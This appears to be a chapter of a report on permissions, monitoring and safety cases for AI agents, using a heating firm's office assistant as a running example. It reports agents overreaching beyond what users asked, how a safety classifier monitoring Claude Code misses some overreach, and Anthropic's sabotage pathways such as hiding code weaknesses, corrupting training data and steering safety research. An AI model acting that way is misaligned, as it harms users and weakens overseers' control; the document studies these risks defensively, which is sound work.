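The most important result for anyone writing an inventory is that Yao and colleagues' search program missed 83 percent of the destructive tools in a sample they checked. They picked 40 of the 1,000 repositories at random and had both language models list every tool. The lists contained 1,519 tools, of which 319 were destructive, and the program had flagged only 54 of those.

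The program failed to extract 131 of the missing tools, often because the code generated them from a table or registered them in an unusual way. A firm would mostly avoid this problem, since its host gets the list of tools from the running server. The program extracted the other 134 but found nothing suspicious about them, so it missed 71 percent of the 188 destructive tools it had extracted.

The program searched more carefully than most managers would. It looked for verbs such as "delete", "send" and "deploy" in the tool's name, a mark labeling the tool as destructive, a warning in the description, and code that asks for confirmation. Someone who only scans a tool list for alarming words would probably miss even more.

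The flagged tools were also unrepresentative. Among them, 28 percent required a confirmation that the model could give, compared with 8.9 percent of all destructive tools. The program searched for confirmation code, so it was more likely to find tools that had it. An inventory made this way would miss some destructive tools and make them look better protected as a group than they are.

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people independently labeled 120 tools by their effects, such as deleting, sending or spending, and by the sensitivity of the data involved. The set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools. Keyword matching reproduced all of a tool's action labels in 43.3 percent of cases, while a language model did so in 72.5 percent. On the 100 tools not used to refine its instructions, the model did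 so in 69.0 percent.

Yan simulated how such errors would affect a rule that forbids a whole category of action, when the model's labels determine which tools the rule covers. The rule failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in the category and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the tools outside it. If the system asked a person whenever the model reported low confidence, the 14 percent fell only to 11, because the model had reported high confidence in most of its mistakes.

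The model also labeled difficult tools inconsistently. When it labeled ten of them ten times each, the action labels for five varied between runs. A firm that uses a model to draft its inventory should therefore run the model several times and have a person check the tools whose labels differ.

### Asking unless a tool is marked safe

Yao and colleagues used the same data to calculate the effects of other defaults. MCP lets a server's author mark a tool as read-only or non-destructive, and a host could ask the user about every tool without such a mark. The figures below are for the 25 applications. The first two columns give shares of the pairs that have a destructive tool. The last gives the share of pairs in which the host or server would ask about a flagged tool that turned out to be harmless.

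| Default | Runs without approval | Server refuses | Asks about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool is marked safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has agreed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Asking for approval unless a tool is marked safe would remove all but 5.4 percent of the unapproved pairs. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that their authors marked as safe. The 5.4 percent figure is probably too low because it leaves out tools that the search missed. Including them raises it to at least 10.6 percent across all 41 hosts.

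The drawback is that needless prompts rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent, mainly because many developers do not mark their tools at all. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random and managed to start 195 of them. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8 percent had no safety marks. Developers almost always marked either all of a server's tools (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers). In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, the unmarked share was 41.5 percent, so a firm should not assume that a small developer's server is as well labeled as a famous one.

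The firm can reduce the number of prompts by marking harmless tools itself as it reviews them. Tools added later will still trigger a prompt. Reviewing five tools would take very little time. The firm should use its own judgment rather than copy the tool authors' labels, because some authors mark destructive tools as safe.

The policy that looks safest in the table, having every server refuse without a person's agreement, would make most destructive tools unusable because few hosts relay the server's question. Servers also cannot tell whether the host has already asked, so across all 41 hosts they would refuse in 14.4 percent of pairs even though the user had just approved the action. Yao and colleagues propose letting hosts declare that they obtain a person's approval, so that servers need to refuse only where nobody has asked.

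None of these defaults establishes whether the action itself is acceptable. The study counts an action as approved if a person had to answer a question, even if they didn't read it.

### What audits of server code found

An auditor who relies on a tool's description can get the tool's effects wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It found a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93 percent), and 35 percent of servers had at least one such tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

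The most common mismatch was a description that overstated what the code could do, which mostly wastes time. But about a quarter of the cases involved undeclared side effects. One tool was described as converting PDF files on the user's own machine, but it uploaded them to an outside service. According to its description, another tool asked for the user's explicit approval before placing orders on a currency exchange, but its code contained no such step. A manager who relied on that description would have wrongly recorded the tool's verdict as "ask".

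A language model made these comparisons, and its answers depended on how the question was worded. In a test on 400 real tools, it found only 47 percent of the known mismatches when asked whether the description and code agreed. It found all of them when asked to look for a mismatch, but it also raised many false alarms. Shi and colleagues therefore asked both questions and had the model settle any conflict between the answers. This method found 97 percent of the mismatches with few false alarms.

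Even so, the count of 1,907 may be too high. About half the tools in the test had a mismatch, and the method wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 without one. If it erred at the same rate among the 17,030 tools with descriptions, roughly a third of its findings would be false alarms, and the true share of mismatched tools would be closer to 7 percent of all tools than 10.

Other audits skip the description and examine what the code can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which searches code for patterns that indicate abilities such as writing files or running commands. The tool can also run a server in an isolated container and record what the server does.

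They tried both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The search flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it could not yet read JavaScript. The trial runs flagged all nine, but the test included no safe servers, so it cannot show how often the trial runs raise false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score of 60.7 despite having quite different faults. The tool may have been reacting to something those servers had in common, such as how they start up, rather than to the faults.

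A scan from October 2026 covered far more servers but gives weaker evidence about each. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to categorize 4,806 servers and note which could read or write files. The scan flagged 787 servers (16.4 percent) that had access to files but that the model had not classed as file tools.

The researchers call this a coarse screening signal and have not measured its accuracy. A server that stores notes between conversations, for example, has a good reason to write files. The figure is best read as a count of servers that need review, not of violations. The heating firm could do the equivalent check by asking why a tool for submitting web forms also reads files, and recording the answer in the inventory.

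### Broad permissions and routine approvals

Even if the host prompts users for approval of the right actions, they can turn the prompts off or stop reading them. Most data on this comes from Anthropic and concerns its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic published the figures to support a change it was making to the product, so they deserve some caution.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, compared with the 93 percent Anthropic had reported earlier. Users can write allow-rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing any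 command.

The 5 and 43 percent may be shares of all users or only of those with an allow-rule, so somewhere between a quarter and a half of users had given the agent almost unlimited permission to run commands. Many of them probably wanted to stop the agent from asking about one routine script. These rules are deliberate, but much broader than the task that prompted them.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of how carefully people read the prompts than the approval rate is. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

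People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The heating firm might therefore get more careful answers if its assistant asked the manager to approve a whole batch of changes, with the effects listed, instead of asking about each record.

Anthropic's remedy is to allow routine actions, such as reading files, and have a second model, the classifier, review riskier ones in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it uses more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or changing shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorized the action.

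Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, which did not authorize it to overwrite the code's history. In a scope error like this, the classifier stretches a real permission to cover a related action. Adding another rule would not help, because a rule against the action already existed. Anthropic says it tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed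 its drawbacks.

The 52 cases also leave out any harmful action that nobody noticed, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The miss rate for unfamiliar types of action could be higher.

### Rules that users write in advance

People might set firmer limits when they decide in advance, away from the pressure of a task, than when they answer prompts during it. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, involving email, a trip to the airport and personal data. The tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

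Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Group | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
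|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Decides on actions a model passes on | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Writes rules in advance | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who decided on every action. They also blocked about 15 points less than the second group, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The researcher had added participants to the rule-writing group late in the study, but the result was similar without them.

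Most of the rules left the decision until the assistant asked. Of the 140 that people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically, and participants approved the other 133 when asked. They approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided on every action. The experiment does not show why the rates differed, but having written a rule may have made people feel that they had already been careful.

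Broad categories explain some of the preference for "ask". A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport that the user wanted. But every action in the private-information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user wanted there, and only 10 of 35 people chose it. They could not have known that when they wrote the rule. Some of the overreach was also fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved and few people would regret.

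Each of the seven overreaching actions belonged to one of the four categories, and everyone had set a rule for every category. The rules therefore covered all seven actions, but 60 percent of them still went ahead. The experiment did not test the effect of missing rules, because the tasks required all five actions outside the categories.

The heating firm could make its "ask" rules firmer by deciding in advance what the answer should usually be. "Ask before any refund, and refuse if no engineer has reported a fault" gives the manager something to check at the prompt. The firm should also be able to change a rule that turns out to be wrong. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users edit or revoke permissions they had given, but few of the systems in the research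 literature did.

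## Arguing in a safety case that the list is complete

The heating firm now has an inventory, a hazard analysis, some test results and a rough idea of how much it has missed. Someone still has to decide whether that is enough to let the assistant work. In dangerous industries, engineers set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case, made up of a claim that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal beginning to 1965, in the British nuclear industry.

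### The tree and its weakest branch

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. Part of the tree for the office assistant might look like this:

- Claim 1: The assistant is acceptably safe for the firm's present office work.
  - Claim 2: The firm has identified all the hazards.
    - Evidence: the tool list from the running servers, with notes from reading the code and from trial runs
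    - Evidence: hazard analyses by two people who worked separately
    - Evidence: 1,000 recent actions, all of types already on the list
  - Claim 3: The firm has handled each hazard.
    - False safety certificate. Evidence: the rule requiring a report from the current visit, and tests in which the assistant had only last year's report
    - Customer data reaching outsiders. Evidence: the rule, and tests of the filter on emails, web forms and typed commands
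    - Quotation sent twice. Evidence: the manager's signed note accepting this risk

Claim 3 may take a lot of work, but a reviewer can check it one hazard at a time. Coverage depends on Claim 2, and even if all the evidence under that claim is sound, the list could still lack the hazard that later hurts somebody.

Many safety cases avoid having to argue that their list of hazards is complete by making claims only about "identified" hazards. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the British judge Haddon-Cave (2017) passes on a warning from the engineer Tim Kelly about cases that claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a log. Kelly objects that the log is often messier than the claim suggests. The word "identified" is another problem, because a firm that had identified no hazards could truthfully make the same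 claim.

### Supporting the completeness claim

The usual support for claim 2 is that several methods with different starting points have stopped finding new hazards. The case should record what each analyst had seen beforehand. Two analyses that began from the same tool list provide little more evidence than one, because both will probably miss the advice the assistant gives in a chat window.

Prompt lists can also support the claim of completeness. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, contains long lists of things developers might forget. Developers have to address these in the safety case, though for some items they can explain why the item doesn't apply. An equivalent list for agents could cover whether the agent can make statements to an authority, act through a stranger's web form, or end up talking to someone in danger. Such a list would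 let a small firm learn from other people's accidents. But it can't include a hazard that hasn't surprised anyone yet, and people may start ticking items without thinking.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, such as when a working camera misreads an unusual scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them:

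| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | The assistant reports a failed boiler as passed | For Anthropic before July 2026, probably the false police tip |
| Not hazardous | The assistant sends a routine quotation | A customer makes an odd but harmless request |

Engineers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones by testing widely. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, so the standard assumes that every project still has unknown hazards.

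The heating firm could do the same by adding a fourth claim to its tree, that a hazard nobody has identified is unlikely to do great damage. The evidence would differ from that for claim 2 and could include a default rule that makes the assistant ask before any unlisted type of action, a limit on emails per hour, and backups that the assistant cannot reach. None of these safeguards requires anyone to have foreseen the hazard. They protect best against large or repeated mistakes and least against a single message that does harm as soon as someone reads it.

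### Recording doubts

Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, makes the authors of a case write down reasons why it might be wrong. These reasons are called defeaters. The authors must answer each one or explain why they accept the doubt that remains. For claim 2, the firm's list might begin:

| Defeater | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Both analysts worked from the tool list and may have missed harmful advice | A third person read 200 chats and added two hazards | Answered |
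| The operator of an outside server could change a tool's code without changing its description | The firm cannot check, but the tool only looks up postcodes | Accepted by the manager |
| The recent actions include no emergencies | None yet | Open |

The third doubt should stop the firm from using the assistant for emergencies until someone has dealt with it, and listing it is not enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that a remaining defeater is acceptable only if someone has assessed the risk, told the people concerned and agreed to bear it.

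British safety regulation requires a risk to be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that the person responsible can stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This rule helps with a hazard whose size people can judge, but much less with the possibility that the list is incomplete.

It is tempting to express that possibility as a number. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the list is complete, and an engineer from another firm then reads it and adds nothing. If something were missing, the engineer might still overlook it 60 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the list is complete rises to

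0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 29%

If five independent reviewers find nothing to add, the probability that the list is complete rises to about 76 percent. But if all five would overlook the same things, the last four reviews provide no information, and the probability stays at 29 percent, where it was after the first. The manager also guessed both starting numbers.

Barrett and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to weigh evidence about an AI model but reported only categories such as "weak confirmation", because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers found that the exercise made them think carefully, but the results were not directly useful. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in such arguments gives trustworthy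 results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of testing the method. Numbers are more useful for narrower claims, such as a statistical limit on how often a known harm occurs. For claim 2, a short list of the most serious open doubts is probably more useful to a decision-maker than a percentage.

### The Nimrod aircraft

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaked fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire-extinguishing system. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before.

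*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the summary of the official review led by Haddon-Cave, which describes how the safety case failed. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task.

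The Ministry of Defence's project team then had to settle the outstanding hazards, and it wrongly rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. A hot-air duct had burst in another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave's review says this should have been a "wake up call".

Hazard H73 was on the list, but the team marked it tolerable without a proper assessment, so the case failed at the step corresponding to the heating firm's claim 3. Counting the entries, however many there were, would not have revealed this. The heating firm should record who chose each verdict and why, since someone under pressure can change "open" to "accepted" in a few seconds.

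The review also blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who flew and maintained it had no part in the safety case, and Haddon-Cave says very few of them even knew the case existed. The heating firm would make the same mistake if it wrote its case without asking the clerks who answer the phone.

### Leveson's objection

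Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo those of Haddon-Cave, who called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies.

The claim that the list is complete seems particularly prone to this bias. If the heating firm's manager asks an engineer to support it, the engineer will probably collect the minutes of meetings and the names of the methods used. If the manager offers a bottle of wine for every missing hazard, the same engineer may read the complaints file.

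Some engineers doubt that the bias is as serious as Leveson suggests. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes*, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why the people who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it too. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post in the same debate, adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation. If so, the bias may come from asking developers to justify their own products, whatever the document is called. This is a reasonable reply, but it means the problem is more common and still affects safety cases.

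Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a case only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case without this bias.

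Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk, and having operators help write them. Feakins and colleagues say that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, have since considered and rejected risk cases. A new name seems less important than assigning someone to prove the case wrong. Barrett's team followed Leveson's own advice and set out to show that the system was unsafe.

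### How AI safety cases justify their lists

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, but they have adopted little of the hazard identification that normally comes first. Mylius found in 2025 that developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but described no systematic method. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries and known ways of failing, which AI agents often lack. They offer reusable templates of claims, arguments and evidence, including some for models that change. Developers can use a template as a reminder to justify their list of hazards, but they still have to find the hazards themselves.

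Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases are arguments made at release, based on tests that found nothing dangerous. They say aircraft engineers rely mainly on decisions made throughout design to reduce the chance of harm, and test flights are only one part of the argument. Their sample case for an AI system covers just two hazardous events, a model helping with weapons of mass destruction and a model only pretending to share its developers' aims. They chose these as illustrations and say it is still unclear which events developers should include.

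Google DeepMind tried to avoid the need for a complete list. Its safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

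If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm in this way, even by a route nobody has imagined. This kind of argument is attractive because it replaces a list of hazards with a condition that every hazard must meet, but someone then has to show that every hazard does meet it.

Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months on their review, in which they looked for counterexamples to the first premise. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated two billion dollars or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over 460 million dollars in 45 minutes because of faulty code. Both incidents required only access to an important system and the failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

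CrowdStrike is the better example because the Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' one-billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were human accidents, but a scheming model with permission to release updates probably would not need exceptional stealth to do similar damage once.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly criticizes this kind of argument for not proving that all routes to harm require these abilities. Safety engineers normally list the routes first, so the paper's own example case, for a company called RobotCorp, adds a breakdown by route and further controls. The condition is therefore useful as a second line of argument, but the list is still necessary.

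### Anthropic's nine pathways

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) call *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a risk report rather than a safety case because it describes the existing risk and does not argue that the risk is below a level set in advance. They conclude that the risk is very low but not negligible.

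The report examines nine pathways, including hiding weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of future models, leaking the company's secrets, and distorting advice to governments. For each, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would need to be, then rates the factors that make this unlikely as weak, moderate or strong.

Anthropic gives two arguments for relying on nine pathways. It first calls them "sufficiently representative", because it expects nearly all the catastrophic risk within the report's scope to pass through one of them, or through something similar that the same safeguards would address. Later, it says that people do not understand these risks deeply and declines to argue that its list is sufficient. It claims only that the evidence in the report also largely deals with any other severe pathway. Much of that evidence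 is general, such as evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its actions during them, and seemed unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

The narrower claim resembles the heating firm's fourth claim, about hazards nobody has identified, and shares its weakness. An agent's poor performance on complex tasks doesn't protect against harm if one simple action is enough to cause it. Anthropic acknowledges that its general evidence is less reassuring about one-off actions, and it considers leaks, which take little skill, the least well mitigated of the nine pathways. A simple pathway that had been overlooked would therefore be the most worrying, although Anthropic expects a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways.

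METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with access to unpublished material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts that low risk on all nine pathways indicates low sabotage risk overall, but is more critical of individual entries. Anthropic did not explain how it judged the complexity of some pathways, mainly targeted sabotage of safety research and corruption of training data. METR also thought the report gave too little attention to "steering", in which a model influences what safety researchers choose to work on instead of spoiling their experiments. In the terms used for rules, this is a scope error, because the list includes research sabotage but describes it too narrowly.

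METR's agreement about the list is only moderate evidence that the list is complete, because the review does not include a separate list of pathways that METR drew up before reading Anthropic's. Barrett's team recommends that reviewers make one, partly so that the developer's list does not influence which pathways they think of.

Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists eight pathways and no longer includes an entry for leaks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the pathways are sufficient and agrees that the risk is very low. But METR says it would be less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is legitimate evidence, but the same kind of evidence reassured people about the Nimrod.

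### Keeping the case true after deployment

A safety case describes a system at one point in time, and the system then changes. Barrett and colleagues note that AI developers' safety cases rely on systems lacking certain abilities, some of which the developers are actively trying to improve. They recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and what observations would invalidate it.

UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds. Similarly, the end of Anthropic's 2025 report pairs important claims with events that would undermine them. For example, the claim that progress is gradual comes into question if a new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last model the report covers. The claim that no major government relies heavily on Claude comes into question if a credible report shows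 a government relying heavily on any language model. Anthropic can easily notice the first event, but noticing the second depends on someone hearing about it.

Under these conditions, the report also covered Claude Opus 4.1, but not Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false police tip. Even if the report had covered Haiku 4.5, it was about catastrophes, and the tip was much too minor to count as one.

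An indicator can also disappear from a safety case between versions. The 2025 report included the claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. METR found no such claim in the corresponding part of the 2026 report and asked for one, because the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker if the claim were false.

The heating firm could manage with a short table:

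| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory includes every tool | The host finds a tool that is not on the saved list | Withhold the tool |
| The manager reads approval requests | The manager approves a planted request that is plainly wrong | Send fewer requests, with the effects stated first |
| The assistant does not handle emergencies | A customer mentions fumes or a smell of gas | Pass the conversation to a person |
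| The list of action types is nearly complete | An incident or near miss fits no type on the list | Reopen claim 2 |

The last row matters most for coverage. Suppose the assistant, trying to be helpful, adds an elderly customer to the gas network's register of vulnerable households without asking her. She finds out and is upset. The quickest fix is a rule against using that register, but the assistant could still sign someone else up for a charity's home visits without asking them.

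A better response treats the incident as evidence about the list:

1. The manager checks whether the list already has a suitable type. If it does, the fault lies in a rule or its enforcement, and claim 3 needs repair.
2. If it does not, the manager adds a type that describes the effect, such as "enroll a customer in an outside scheme".
3. The manager looks for related types, such as canceling a customer's contract with another company or making a complaint in the customer's name.
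4. Someone works out why each method missed the type. Here, the analysts may have listed harms to customers' safety and money but not to their privacy or independence, so they should go through the other action types again with those losses in mind.

The firm should include near misses, such as a registration form that the assistant filled in but a clerk stopped. It also needs a way for customers to report problems, since the assistant's own record would show only that it submitted a form successfully.
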